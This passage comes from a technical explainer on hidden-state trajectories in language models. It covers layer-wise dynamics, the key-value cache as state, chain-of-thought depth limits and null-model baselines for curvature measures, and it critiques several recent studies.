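The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two Llama 3.2 models, except in the final layer of Mistral and the Llama 3.2 models. It results from training, since it disappeared when Sarfati and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones. The trajectories then ran almost straight and parallel, and the remainder was far from Gaussian.

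### Where the noise comes from

Sarfati and colleagues stress that each trajectory is completely deterministic. The noise appears because their rule sees only one position and pools many texts.

Let c stand for the hidden states at all earlier positions. The true update depends on both h and c:

    h(t, l+1) = F_l( h(t, l), c )

A rule that uses only h(t, l) can at best predict the average result over all the texts that share this hidden state. The difference between the true result and this average is the noise. Suppose a hidden state is the single number 5, and the context moves it to 6 in half of the texts and to 4 in the other half. The best prediction from the number alone is 5, with noise of plus or minus 1. The number and the context together determine the result exactly, so running the same text again gives the same result.

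A linear rule adds to the remainder because it can't capture any nonlinearity in the layer. Reducing the hidden state to fewer dimensions also adds to the remainder, because the discarded components can still affect the next step.

The influence of a text or a word can persist across layers, unlike independent random noise, which would change from layer to layer. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear and Does Not Descend Its Own Density*, Quemy (2026) found such persistence in Pythia-160M. Quemy grouped positions in 25,000 Wikipedia articles by the token that came next and averaged each group's hidden states at every layer, which produced 25,268 trajectories. The trajectory for "noon", for example, averages the hidden states at all the positions just before "noon".

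Quemy fitted a rule with noise to these averages and used it to simulate new trajectories from the first layer to the last. When the simulation drew fresh noise at every layer, the trajectories were too close together, with a spread halfway through the network of 0.53 times that of the real trajectories. When each simulated token instead used the sequence of deviations from one real token, the spread was between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real value, except at the final step. Much of the apparent noise was therefore a lasting property of each token.

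### Are the steps linear?

Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) found that a linear map could align the hidden states of neighbouring layers with a similarity score of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match (cited in Kayal and Dashti, 2026, *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*).

Kayal and Dashti used Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system by how functions of its state change. The right function can make a nonlinear rule linear. For example, squaring x is not linear, but it doubles the logarithm of x. Their main fit uses the numbers in the hidden state as the functions, so it amounts to finding one matrix A for which h(l+1) ≈ A · h(l) at every layer.

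They fitted a separate matrix for each of 57 exam subjects, using 100 questions per subject and the 36-layer model Qwen2.5-3B. The average error was 18% of the length of the next hidden state. By their measure, the fit explained about 99% of the variance in the middle layers, but almost none at the first step and 73% at the last. Using one matrix for every layer treats the layers as an autonomous system, in which the same rule applies at each step. The good fit in the middle layers therefore suggests that those layers act in fairly similar ways.

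A high score for predicting the next hidden state can be misleading, because most of that state is carried over unchanged. Suppose a hidden state has length 100 and the next layer adds a step of length 10. Predicting no change gives an error of about 10%. Kayal and Dashti's measure is one minus the squared error, so this prediction would score about 99%.

They checked for this on five subjects. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.245, compared with 0.190 for the fitted matrix. These averages imply that the matrix explains very roughly 40% of the squared length of the step (1 − (0.190/0.245)² ≈ 0.40), so its advantage over predicting no change is much smaller than the figure of 99% suggests.

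Kayal and Dashti also tried a nonlinear version and conclude that a linear fit is sufficient. The nonlinear version's lowest error was 0.64, which is worse than predicting no change, so it fitted too badly to show much about whether the layers are linear.

Quemy scored predictions of the step itself. With hidden states reduced to 16 dimensions, a quadratic rule predicted the steps better than an affine one (a matrix plus a constant vector) at all twelve layers of Pythia-160M, typically explaining 83% of the variation compared with 69%. But when Quemy built an artificial flow that was affine in all 768 dimensions and reduced it in the same way, the quadratic rule still did better, by 88% of the original margin. Most of the apparent curvature therefore came from reducing the states to 16 dimensions.

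When Quemy predicted steps at full width, those of the averaged trajectories were only about 3% non-affine, but the median for 64,000 individual hidden states was 17%. Averaging over contexts had removed most of the nonlinearity.

| Study | What the fit predicts | Whose path | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues | State one or more layers ahead | Last token of each text | Linear map plus Gaussian remainder |
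| Kayal and Dashti | Next state | Prompts within one subject | About 99% explained in the middle layers |
| Quemy | Step | Average for each next token | About 3% non-affine |
| Quemy | Step | Individual hidden states | Median of 17% non-affine |

These findings mostly do not conflict. The relation between neighbouring hidden states can be nearly linear even if the steps between them are nonlinear, because the steps are small compared with the states. A linear map can approximate a middle layer with little compute, but it misses a substantial part of what the layer does to an individual text.

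Sarfati and colleagues describe the remainder as equally large in every direction, while Quemy finds that it is correlated across directions and depends on the hidden state. The two studies used different models and different kinds of trajectory, so their findings may not directly contradict each other.

### Do the layers move states towards crowded regions?

If a layer pushed hidden states towards regions where many others lie, the average step would follow the slope of the density, like a ball rolling uphill towards the most crowded point. Quemy tested a general version of this idea:

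    average step = D · (slope of the log-density)

D is a matrix that may stretch the slope but cannot reverse it. Under this equation, the angle between the step and the slope would be less than 90° for every token. In Pythia-160M, it was less than 90° for 48% of tokens. When Quemy paired each step with the slope at a different token, the figure was 49%, so the density gave no useful information about the direction of the step.

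The steps may still follow some other landscape. The best landscape Quemy fitted accounted for 55% to 96% of the predictable movement, depending on the layer. The rest was rotation, which no landscape can produce. Some of that rotation may have come from reducing the hidden states to 16 dimensions.

This result does not contradict the clustering theorem. Quemy's density describes average trajectories for the whole vocabulary, while the particles in the theorem are the tokens of a single text. Tokens within a text could attract one another even if the averages showed no movement towards crowded regions.

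## Is the sequence of hidden states across tokens a dynamical system of its own?

The hidden states in one row of the grid form a dynamical system of their own only if each state, together with the next token, determines the next state. In a transformer, this condition fails at every layer above the input. The state that determines what comes next is much larger, and is either the whole text so far or the key-value cache.

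### The text as the state

A language model on its own has no memory. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, describe it as a fixed function that responds to the same text in the same way whenever it runs. Memory appears when software feeds the output back in. The context, which is the stretch of text the model can attend to, then works like a queue. With room for four tokens, one step looks like this:

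    [The, ferry, leaves, at] + noon → [ferry, leaves, at, noon]

The context is a complete state because it determines the probabilities of the next token, and the old context and the chosen token together determine the new context. Pakniyat proves that generation is therefore a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The weights stay fixed, so the same probabilities apply whenever a context recurs, which makes the system autonomous. The number of states is finite, though GPT-2-small has about 10^4814 possible full contexts (50,257 to the power of 1,024).

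Some writers use the text itself as the trajectory, rather than either path through the grid. Jan K does this in *Semiotic physics*, a post in the *Simulator seminar sequence*, which covers janus's theory treating the model as a simulator of the characters and events in its text. In the post, a transition rule turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, a sampling procedure picks a token, and an evolution operator appends it. These definitions don't mention hidden states, so two models with completely different hidden states would have the same transition rule if they assigned the same probabilities to every continuation.

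Jan K calls each token a state, but a single token is not a complete state. In the post's main example, Jan K had OpenAI's ada model generate coin flips by allowing only the tokens "0" and "1". After four or five identical results in a row, the model kept predicting the same result with high probability. The probabilities for the next flip therefore differ after one zero and after five, even though the latest token is "0" in both cases. metasemi's *a note on semiotic physics* identifies the growing text as the state and compares it to the tape of a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that keeps its memory on a tape.

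The post also has two propositions, which Jan K revised after readers pointed out errors. The first is that a particular text becomes ever less likely as it gets longer if every token's probability stays below some limit under 1. If the limit is 99%, a particular continuation of 1,000 tokens has a probability of at most about 0.004%. Jan K notes that a model caught in a repeating loop may not meet this condition.

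The second proposition estimates the probability of getting from one token to another in a given number of steps. It replaces the sum over all routes with the probability of the single most likely one. This can't be right in general. Ten flips of a fair coin end on tails half the time, but any particular sequence of ten flips has a probability of only 1 in 1,024. The estimate works when a few sequences have most of the probability, as they do with ada's repetitive flips.

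Jan K suggests comparing texts by meaning using vectors from a separate embedding model. Paths through those vectors are not hidden-state trajectories of the model that wrote the text.

### The key-value cache as the state

The key-value cache is also a complete state when combined with the newest token. If C(t) is the cache after t tokens and x(t+1) is the next token, one generation step is:

    logits(t+1) = G( C(t), x(t+1) )
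    C(t+1) = C(t) plus the new keys and values for x(t+1)

*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer is a form of recurrent neural network (RNN), an older design that carries a state from each token to the next. An ordinary RNN's state has a fixed size, while a transformer's grows with the text because every token adds a key and a value at each layer. In GPT-2-small, the state grows by 18,432 numbers per token, reaching about 18.9 million for a full context.

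*Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the cache plus the top-layer hidden state of the latest token, and proves that together they carry everything that links the past text to the future text. Pakniyat instead pairs the cache with the newest token. The two definitions describe different moments in the same step. When the model has just processed "at", the software still needs the top-layer state to choose the next token. Once it has chosen "noon", the cache and "noon" are enough.

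As long as the text fits in the context, the cache contains no information that the text lacks, because the model computes the cache from the text. When the text no longer fits, some systems delete the oldest cache entries. The remaining entries can still hold information about the deleted tokens, as in DeLise and Cromelin's secret-code test. The cache then still determines the future, but the tokens left in the window no longer do. In GPT-2, though, each position has its own learned vector, so when the first token drops out and the others move down one place, the software has to recompute the cache to match the new context.

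Pakniyat calls the cache a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning the smallest summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the future. The cache is sufficient but probably not minimal, since the text takes up far less space and determines the same future.

Oren and colleagues tested how much of the cache a model needs. Their method, TOVA, limits the cache to a fixed size and, at each step, deletes the entry that receives the least attention. They tested it on three models of about 7 billion parameters with texts of 4,096 tokens. With 512 entries, an eighth of the full cache, the models predicted the text of books almost as well as with the full cache. Simpler methods, such as keeping only the most recent entries, needed at least half of the full cache to do as well.

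Other tasks needed more of the cache. TOVA had to keep half of it to come close to full performance on questions about research papers, where the answer can depend on one detail. So a small cache can be a good approximate state for ordinary prediction but a poor one for retrieving a particular fact.

Oomerjee and colleagues changed the contents of the cache instead of its size. They added a small network that rewrites some entries whenever the model finishes a line of reasoning. The text so far stays the same, but later steps read different keys and values. Accuracy on mathematics tests rose by up to 6.6 percentage points in selected cases.

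### What can later tokens read?

The hidden states in the top row feed only the unembedding, so they never enter the cache. In the three-layer ferry example, h(4, 3) is the top state above "at". If a researcher replaced it with a different vector and the software still chose "noon", all later tokens would be the same, given the same random draws.

Replacing h(4, 2) could have a much larger effect, because the third layer computes a key and a value from it that "noon" and all later tokens can attend to.

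So a top-layer hidden state affects the future only through the chosen token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so one token can carry at most about 15.6 bits. In the earlier lens table, "noon" had a probability of 64% at one layer and 93% at the next. Under greedy decoding, a top state that gave "noon" either probability would produce the same token, so the token would not show how confident the prediction was.

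A model carries forward more than its words, though people sometimes conclude otherwise from this. Only the top layer's output is passed on solely through the words. The lower layers may already have computed the same confidence, and later tokens can read it from the cache.

Information in the grid moves up one layer at a time and returns to the bottom only through the chosen token. The hidden state h(4, 1) can affect h(5, 2) through the cache, but it can affect h(5, 1) only by changing which token comes fifth. Under teacher forcing, the tokens are fixed, so a hidden state cannot affect later states in its own row.

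The post *information flow in transformers*, by nostalgebraist, explains this restriction by comparing the transformer to a computer program that runs once for each token and has one block of memory per layer. At each block, a run writes to its own cell, then reads that cell and the cells of all earlier runs. It must visit the blocks in order and can use each only once.

This creates a trade-off. Suppose the program visits one block after 20% of its work and another after 80%. The later block can store the result of much more computation, but the next run can't read that result until it is also 80% finished, which leaves little time to use it. The earlier block contains only simple results but leaves the next run plenty of time to use them. nostalgebraist explains that this restriction allows the model to train on all tokens in parallel, although it seems wasteful during generation.

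A more optimistic account is based on the number of routes the cache provides. To get from h(1, 0), at the bottom of the first column, to h(4, 3), at the top of the fourth, information has to pass through three layers and move three positions to the right. It can move all three positions in one layer or divide them among the layers, which gives ten possible routes. In GPT-2-small, there are about 470 trillion routes from the bottom layer to the top layer 100 positions later.

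Less information may get through than the number of routes suggests, because the routes share the same cells, each of which holds only 768 numbers, and attention may give most routes very little weight. Still, the existence of these routes rules out the claim that a model can never access what it computed internally at earlier tokens. Experiments such as the secret-code test are needed to find out how much of that access a trained model uses.

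### Why does a one-vector recursion fail?

*ControlJEPA* introduces hidden-state trajectories with this equation, in which h is the top-layer hidden state and x is the input token:

    h(t+1) = F( h(t), x(t+1) )

This is how an ordinary RNN works. A transformer does not compute h(t+1) from h(t), and knowing h(t) may not be enough to determine h(t+1).

In an invented example, a model has to repeat a drinks order. One context reads "Order: tea with milk. Repeat: tea" and another reads "Order: tea with lemon. Repeat: tea". The next word should be "with" in both, followed by "milk" in the first and "lemon" in the second. The model's top-layer state has just three numbers, which score "with", "milk" and "lemon".

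| Order | Top state after "tea" | Top state after "with" |
|---|---|---|
| Tea with milk | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 5, 0) |
| Tea with lemon | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 5) |

After "tea", the two contexts have the same top state, and the next token is "with" in both. F would have to turn identical inputs into two different outputs, which no function can do. The transformer can produce different outputs because its cache still contains the keys and values for "milk" or "lemon", which attention can read when the model processes "with".

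In a real model, the two top states would probably not be exactly equal. If every context produced a different vector, some function F would exist, because it could use the vector to look up the whole context. But the model doesn't compute this function, which could be extremely irregular. Suppose the states after "tea" were 0.01 apart. The states after "with" are 7.07 apart, so F would have to magnify the difference about 700 times. A researcher who fitted F to recorded states might mistake this for extreme sensitivity to small changes, when the larger difference came from the cache.

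A correct equation includes more of the past than h(t) alone. Soatto and colleagues write the next output as a function of all previous tokens plus a noise term for sampling. Replacing h(t) with the cache, C(t), also gives a correct equation.

*ControlJEPA* partly avoids the problem in its stability analysis, which uses a second equation with an extra term for everything else that affects the next state, including earlier hidden states. Because this term can account for the whole context, the equation holds even if the current state contributes nothing, so we can learn little from it about how the model works.

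The method's main bound does not need either equation. It concerns V, the squared distance of a hidden state from the straight line between two chosen states, divided by the squared length of that line. The training method penalises steps that break this condition:

    V(t+1) ≤ γ · V(t) + τ

With γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, a path that starts on the line can have a V of at most 0.02 after one step, 0.03 after two and 0.035 after three. V never exceeds 0.04, so the path's distance from the line stays within 20% of the line's length. The bound on V follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any sequence of numbers that meets the condition.

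This condition describes the shape of the path. In control theory, a condition of this kind usually means that a system recovers from a disturbance, but it can't mean that here, because changing the top-layer state at one token of a fixed text would not affect the later states. Training can still change the path's shape, and perhaps improve the model's answers, because it adjusts the weights that produce all the hidden states.

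### What can a fitted equation still claim?

An equation can be useful without describing how the network computes its next state. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted one to the top-layer hidden states at the ends of sentences. They recorded eight models reasoning through benchmark questions, which gave about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps.

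Their equation has this form, where n counts sentences:

    h(n+1) = h(n) + V · ( M_z · Vᵀ · h(n) + b_z ) + noise_z

The matrix V selects 40 directions in the space of hidden states. The index z stands for one of four hidden regimes, which Carson and Reisizadeh interpret as phases of reasoning. Each regime has its own matrix M_z, constant b_z and amount of noise. The regime can change after each sentence, with probabilities that depend on the current regime.

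A single linear rule explained 51% of the variance in the next state, and the rule with four regimes explained 68% on held-out trajectories. In a separate comparison, the full version explained 74% and a version with only one regime explained 58%. A third version, which carried the old state over and added only a constant for each regime, explained 35%. The current state therefore helps predict the next one, beyond the fact that some of it persists.

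The regimes probably help because they stand in for some of the missing context. The method estimates the current regime from all the hidden states so far, so two contexts with the same current state but different histories can lead to different predictions, as the two drinks orders require. But four regimes add only two bits of memory. The noise term has to account for everything else the context contributes, as it did in the rule that Sarfati and colleagues fitted along the layers. Across tokens, it must also cover the randomness of sampling.

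The fit has other limits. The 40 directions account for only about half of the variance in the hidden states, and Carson and Reisizadeh removed steps below a minimum size to reduce noise. For this reason, they present the equation as a practical approximation. They also describe it as a stand-in for a process in continuous time, although their data contain no observations between sentences.

The fitted rule also depends on which model produced the text. A rule fitted to Llama-2-70B's solutions to math problems explained 73% of the variance in similar solutions by the same model. It explained 65% when the model worked on a different kind of question, and 48% when Mistral-7B solved the math problems.

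In another test, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misleading statements into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, and after each step asked the model whether the claim was true. A version with three regimes predicted whether the model would accept the claim after 50 steps, with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. Their table lists accuracies of 55% and 52% for a linear rule, but their text gives a range of 62% to 78% for the simpler methods.

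Carson and Reisizadeh report that, once a model entered the misinformation regime, its hidden states showed a strong pull towards accepting the claim. This pattern in the recorded states doesn't show that one top-layer state influences the next, because the misleading statements stay in the context and can influence every later sentence directly. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the top-layer state at the end of a sentence while keeping the text and the cache the same. Given the structure of the grid, this would change nothing later, whereas removing the misleading statements from the context could change a great deal.

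### How many steps can the model compute in sequence?

The cache can carry a lot of information forward, but it does not let the model perform a longer sequence of operations. Every move through the grid, including a move to a later position, goes up one layer. A route from any input to any output in a single pass therefore goes through at most L layers, however long the text is. In GPT-2-small, the limit is 12 layers, whether the context has 10 tokens or 1,000.

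During generation, each chosen token becomes the next input and can pass through all the layers again. After T generation steps in a model with L layers, a chain of dependent operations can be up to T × L layers long. For 100 tokens generated by GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers, the limit is 1,200 layers. Under teacher forcing, the limit is 12 layers because the input tokens don't depend on the model's output.

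In the standard design, information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the chosen token, which carries at most 15.6 bits in GPT-2. If a calculation needs more than L layers in sequence, the model must write intermediate results into the text. Some newer designs feed hidden states back as input, which lets more information through.

This helps to explain why chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, can make harder problems solvable. In 2023, Feng and colleagues studied tasks such as evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations. They proved that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer of fixed depth would have to be impractically large to answer directly for long inputs. A transformer of constant size can solve the same tasks if it writes out the steps.

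In the same year, Merrill and Sabharwal examined how the problems a transformer can solve depend on how fast the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. Logarithmic growth helps little, but linear growth lets the model solve new kinds of problems. Polynomial growth lets it solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, under some technical assumptions about the architecture.

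These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, which training may not find. T × L is also only an upper limit on depth. A model that writes 100 tokens of filler before its answer has the same limit as one that writes 100 tokens of working, but it may not use the extra depth for the calculation.

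## Do curvature, length and smoothness mean the same in both directions?

Researchers use the same formulas to measure length and curvature through the layers and across the tokens, but a path without any structure gives different values in the two directions. A 100° turn between steps is sharper than such a path's typical turn through the layers, but gentler than its typical turn across the tokens.

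### The measurements

Let x(0), x(1), ..., x(N) be the points of either path. These are the hidden states in one column of the grid for the path through the layers, and in one row for the path across tokens.

    step:           d(k) = x(k) − x(k−1)
    turning angle:  cos θ(k) = d(k) · d(k+1) / ( |d(k)| · |d(k+1)| )
    path length:    |d(1)| + |d(2)| + ... + |d(N)|
    chord:          |x(N) − x(0)|
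    length-to-chord ratio = path length / chord

A path that goes 3 units east and then 4 units north has one turning angle, of 90°. Its length is 7 and its chord is 5, so the ratio of length to chord is 1.4. A straight path has turning angles of 0° and a ratio of 1. Researchers call a path with small turning angles smooth, straight or coherent.

To interpret a measured value, we need a null model, which is a structureless process whose statistics show what the measure gives by default.

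### The default along the layers

Along the layers, the steps are the vectors that the network adds to the residual stream. The simplest null model is a random walk, in which these vectors all have the same length a and point in independent random directions.

Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the angle between them is typically within about 2° of 90°, so the turning angle is close to 90° and its cosine is close to 0. The squared chord is the sum of the squared steps plus products of different steps, which average zero:

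    chord² ≈ N · a²
    ratio ≈ N · a / (a · √N) = √N

In a model with 32 layers that each add a vector of length 10, the path is 320 long and the chord is about 57, which gives a ratio of 5.7.

Unequal steps lower this ratio. If each of the 32 steps is 10% longer than the one before, the default falls to 4.4, because the last few steps account for most of both the length and the chord.

If the updates added to the hidden state are unrelated to each other, the trajectory is a random walk, which serves as the default baseline. An untrained network is a separate baseline, and its trajectories turn much less, as in the random-weight GPT-2 of Sarfati and colleagues.

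### The default across tokens

Across tokens, the model computes the states in separate columns, so the matching null model draws the states independently, instead of the steps.

Suppose each state varies around a common average, with a mean squared distance of s² from it. The average cancels out of every step, so we can measure all states from there. The product of two successive steps is:

    d(1) · d(2) = ( x(1) − x(0) ) · ( x(2) − x(1) )
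                = x(1)·x(2) − x(1)·x(1) − x(0)·x(2) + x(0)·x(1)

Products of different states average zero, so the dot product of the two steps averages −s². Each step has a mean squared length of 2s², so the cosine is −s²/(2s²) = −1/2 and the turning angle is 120°. The cosine is negative because both steps contain the middle state x(1), once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Similarly, when rolling a die, a six is usually followed by a lower number, although the rolls have no tendency to alternate.

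The length of this path is N · √2 · s, but the chord is √2 · s, because the last state is no further from the first than any other state is. The ratio is therefore N. A row of 512 tokens has 511 steps, so its default ratio is about 511, while a random walk with the same number of steps would have a ratio of 22.6. The default doubles when the text doubles in length, so ratios from texts of different lengths are not comparable.

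Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their states are probably more alike than independent draws. Let r be the correlation between neighbours, and let it fall to r² two tokens apart, r³ three tokens apart, and so on. The same calculation gives:

    d(1) · d(2) = s² · (r − 1 − r² + r) = −s² · (1 − r)²
    |d|² = 2s² · (1 − r)
    cosine = −(1 − r) / 2

The ratio becomes N · √( (1 − r) / (1 − r^N) ), which is close to N · √(1 − r) for long texts.

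| Null model | Cosine | Turning angle | Ratio, 32 steps | Ratio, 511 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps (layers) | 0 | 90° | 5.7 | 22.6 |
| Independent states (tokens) | −0.5 | 120° | 32 | 511 |
| States with r = 0.2 (tokens) | −0.4 | 114° | 28.6 | 457 |

The 120° default requires no assumption about how the states vary. Any three states form a triangle, whose angles add up to 180°. If the three come in random order, each corner is equally likely to be in the middle, so the average angle there is 60° and the average turn is 180° − 60° = 120°. Shuffling the recorded states of a row therefore gives an average turn of 120° in any model, as long as the states are all different.

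The average cosine is less fixed for shuffled states and can be anywhere from −1/2, when all triangles are equilateral, to −1/3, when all are flat. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 form a flat triangle. Two of their six orders continue in the same direction and four reverse, so the average turn is 120° and the average cosine is −1/3.

### Is a cosine of −0.4 an oscillation?

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, reports a "universal oscillatory signature" in language models' reasoning. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, used greedy decoding to answer questions in law, science, code and mathematics in up to 512 tokens. Anderson then used teacher forcing to record the top-layer state at every generated token.

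The measure, called coherence, is the average cosine between consecutive steps across these tokens. It was −0.40 in six of the eight combinations of model and subject, and −0.42 for code and mathematics in the smaller model. Anderson takes 0 as the value for a random walk and concludes that the models zigzag through the space of hidden states.

If steps are independent, the average cosine between consecutive steps is zero, so zero is a suitable baseline for the layers. For a row of token states, the baseline is −0.5, which assumes that the states themselves are independent. A correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring states raises the average cosine to −0.4, and a correlation of 0.16 raises it to −0.42. Independent states could also produce either value if their distances from the mean state vary enough, since this variation can raise the average cosine as high as −1/3.

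Oscillation would leave a different trace. If r₁ is the correlation between neighbouring states and r₂ the correlation between states two tokens apart, the cosine is:

    cosine = −1/2 + (r₁ − r₂) / ( 2 · (1 − r₁) )

If a path alternates between two regions, states two tokens apart are more alike than neighbours, so r₂ is larger than r₁ and the cosine is below −1/2. For example, the cosine is −0.83 when r₁ = −0.5 and r₂ = 0.5. Anderson's values are above −1/2, so on this formula neighbouring states are slightly more alike than states two tokens apart, the opposite of what alternation would produce.

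Anderson's measurement may well be right, but the value is close to what almost any sequence of weakly related vectors would give. The null model gives about −0.4 without attention or MLPs, which also explains why the value hardly changes with the subject or the size of the model. Anderson suggests that the value reflects an interplay between attention and the MLPs, but these operations alternate within a column, and Anderson measured only the top state of each column.

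Some other results in *The Geometry of Thought* also need a baseline. One is the number of directions that account for 95% of the variation in hidden states, which fell from 501 to 274 for legal questions in the larger model. Anderson calculated this number from the state at the last token of each prompt, so it describes the model just before it begins to answer. The number also depends on sample size. The code dataset has 164 problems, and 164 points can vary in at most 163 directions, so the low values for code (92 to 115) are not comparable with those for mathematics, which come from 7,473 problems.

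Another result is that the "alignment" of trajectories rose from 0.72 to 0.94 for law. Alignment compares each answer's displacement, from its first state to its last, with the average displacement. Every answer starts from the same final token of the chat format, and many may finish on the same end token, so displacements could align even if the states in between were independent.

### Do models straighten the path across tokens?

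More careful work compares curvature between layers, without assuming a default of zero. It began with Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), who found that the turning angle across tokens is near chance in early layers and lowest in the middle layers, particularly for predictable text. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) summarise this result in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* and reproduce the pattern in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the path was straightest around layer 23.

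Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured straightening on 600 narrative passages in Gemma-2-27B, defining it as the average turning angle in the first layer minus the average in a later one. Straightening grew through the early layers, peaked in layers 15 to 25, and declined towards the final layers, where they suspect the states have to return to the geometry of the vocabulary.

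They then shuffled the tokens within each passage, keeping the architecture, vocabulary and text length the same. This removed much of the straightening, so the effect depends on word order. Shuffled text is the most important null model for this question, and it does not reproduce the full effect.

The purpose of the effect is less clear. The usual explanation is that a straight path makes the next state predictable by linear extrapolation, which means continuing in the direction of the last step. If all steps have length 1 and the path turns by an angle θ, repeating the last step gives a squared error of 2 − 2 cos θ, and predicting no change gives a squared error of 1. At 120°, repeating the step gives an error of 3. It does better than predicting no change only if the turning angle is below 60°, and even a shortened step in the same direction helps only below 90°.

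In the null model with correlated states, raising r brings the angle down from 120° towards 90° but never below it. A fall within this range can simply mean that the states change more slowly from token to token, as they would if the middle layers represented the topic of a passage more strongly than its individual words. A straightening score is a difference between two angles, so it doesn't show whether the path has become straight enough to extrapolate.

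Hosseini and colleagues also studied straightening as a model learns from its context. They assigned 36 common words to the squares of a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model the words along a random walk. With a longer context, the model gave higher scores to words on neighbouring squares, and its path over new five-word walks became straighter in the middle layers. The average straightening and the average score for neighbouring words had a correlation of 0.99 across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens.

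This correlation is based on five pairs of averages, and both measures rise with context, so it can't show which causes the other. Slower change would be enough to explain the straightening here too, if the model came to represent neighbouring squares with similar vectors.

When the context was a list of questions and answers, straightening appeared where the format repeated and disappeared elsewhere, even though the model could still learn the task. Straightening therefore seems to depend on the kind of text and is not a general requirement for prediction.

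### Does the curvature affect the next prediction?

King and colleagues tested whether sharper bends in the path go with greater uncertainty about the next token. They averaged the last three turning angles at each token and compared the result with the entropy of the model's prediction, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Sharper bends did go with higher entropy, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so the angle accounted for at most about 2% of the variance in entropy.

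The correlation with entropy doesn't depend on a default value, because it compares tokens within one layer. In Pythia, the path was about as curved at every layer as at the input for roughly the first 0.7% of training. After that, the path began to straighten in the early and middle layers, and the correlation strengthened.

King and colleagues got stronger evidence from an intervention. They shifted one token's hidden state at a middle layer by 20% of the distance to the next token's state, let the forward pass continue, and recorded how the curvature and the entropy changed. For each token, they tried 300 shifts along directions in which the text's own path had been moving and 300 shifts unrelated to that path. Curvature and entropy changed together only with the first kind of shift.

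The shifted state affects the prediction through the layers above it at the same token position. The experiment shows that the directions separating recent states matter to the output. But every shift changes the state's content as well as the bend in the trajectory, so it is hard to tell whether the bend itself has an effect.

King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in layers 7 and 8. The penalty reduced entropy modestly without making the models worse at predicting new text. The comparison covered only sentences whose curvature had changed in the intended direction, so the effect on text in general may be smaller.

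Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, tested whether the path keeps its direction. For each word in a set of stories, Barenholtz fitted a line to GPT-2's hidden states for the previous three words and measured the absolute cosine between that line and the step to the current word. At layer 6, the average was 0.44 for the current word and 0.10 for the next. Random vectors would give 0.029, so the 0.44 suggests that the path keeps its direction for one word.

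However, the fitted line and the step to the current word share a state, just as two successive steps do. Independent states would give a cosine of −0.5 between the line and the step, and taking the absolute value removes the minus sign. With r = 0.2, the expected values are −0.44 for the current word and −0.09 for the next. For a window of five words, the same r gives absolute values of 0.41 and 0.08, close to the 0.39 and 0.09 that Barenholtz measured. The path at layer 6 is therefore probably turning back towards its average, as a sequence of weakly correlated states does by default.

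The null model doesn't explain all of the measurements. At layer 6, it predicts about 0.03 two and three words later, but the measured value was still 0.08. In the final layer, the measured value was 0.61 for the current word and 0.54 for each of the next three. These final-layer values may be high because the final states vary mainly along a few directions. Steps confined to fewer directions tend to have a larger absolute cosine, which reaches 1 when they all lie along one line. A baseline that assumes 768 equally important directions would then be far too low.

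Barenholtz also found that people read a word more slowly when its state was far from the fitted line's prediction. Among words that were easy for the model to predict, reading times were about 0.8% longer when this distance was large. The objection does not undermine this result, because it compares words with each other and does not depend on the path keeping its direction.

### Do the layers bend more than a random walk?

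Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, compare attention to gravity and predict that a word's path through the layers will bend. They tested this on BERT and related models, which read a whole text at once, in both directions, and do not generate text. They traced one noun or verb through the layers in each of 100 sentences.

The null model is suitable for trajectories through the layers. It keeps the length of every step and replaces the directions with random ones, 1,000 times for each word. In most models, the resulting ratios are slightly below the square root of the number of layers, as expected when the steps differ in length.

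| Model | Layers | √layers | Null ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 2.45 | 2.39 | 3.29 |
| BERT base | 12 | 3.46 | 3.42 | 5.29 |
| DeBERTaV3 base | 12 | 3.46 | 2.63 | 2.71 |
| BERT large | 24 | 4.90 | 4.72 | 10.07 |

Most paths had a clearly higher ratio of length to chord than a random walk. Di Sipio and colleagues write that every test was significant, but in their table the ratio for the small version of DeBERTaV3 was 0.10 below the null value, with a p-value of 1.00.

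A high ratio means that later steps partly cancel earlier ones. In DistilRoBERTa, none of the 500 turning angles was above 100°, yet the ratio was 3.73 against a null value of 2.28. Most of the cancelling must therefore happen between non-adjacent layers, where the turning angle cannot detect it.

The design of these models may explain part of the excess. Unlike GPT-2, BERT and its relatives normalise the residual stream itself after each addition. This keeps the hidden state at a roughly constant length, so the path can't keep moving outward as a random walk does. The formula for correlated states shows how large this effect could be. For twelve steps with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring states, it gives a ratio of 5.6 and a turning angle of 96°. BERT base had a ratio of 5.29, and all but 45 of its 1,100 angles were between 80° and 100°.

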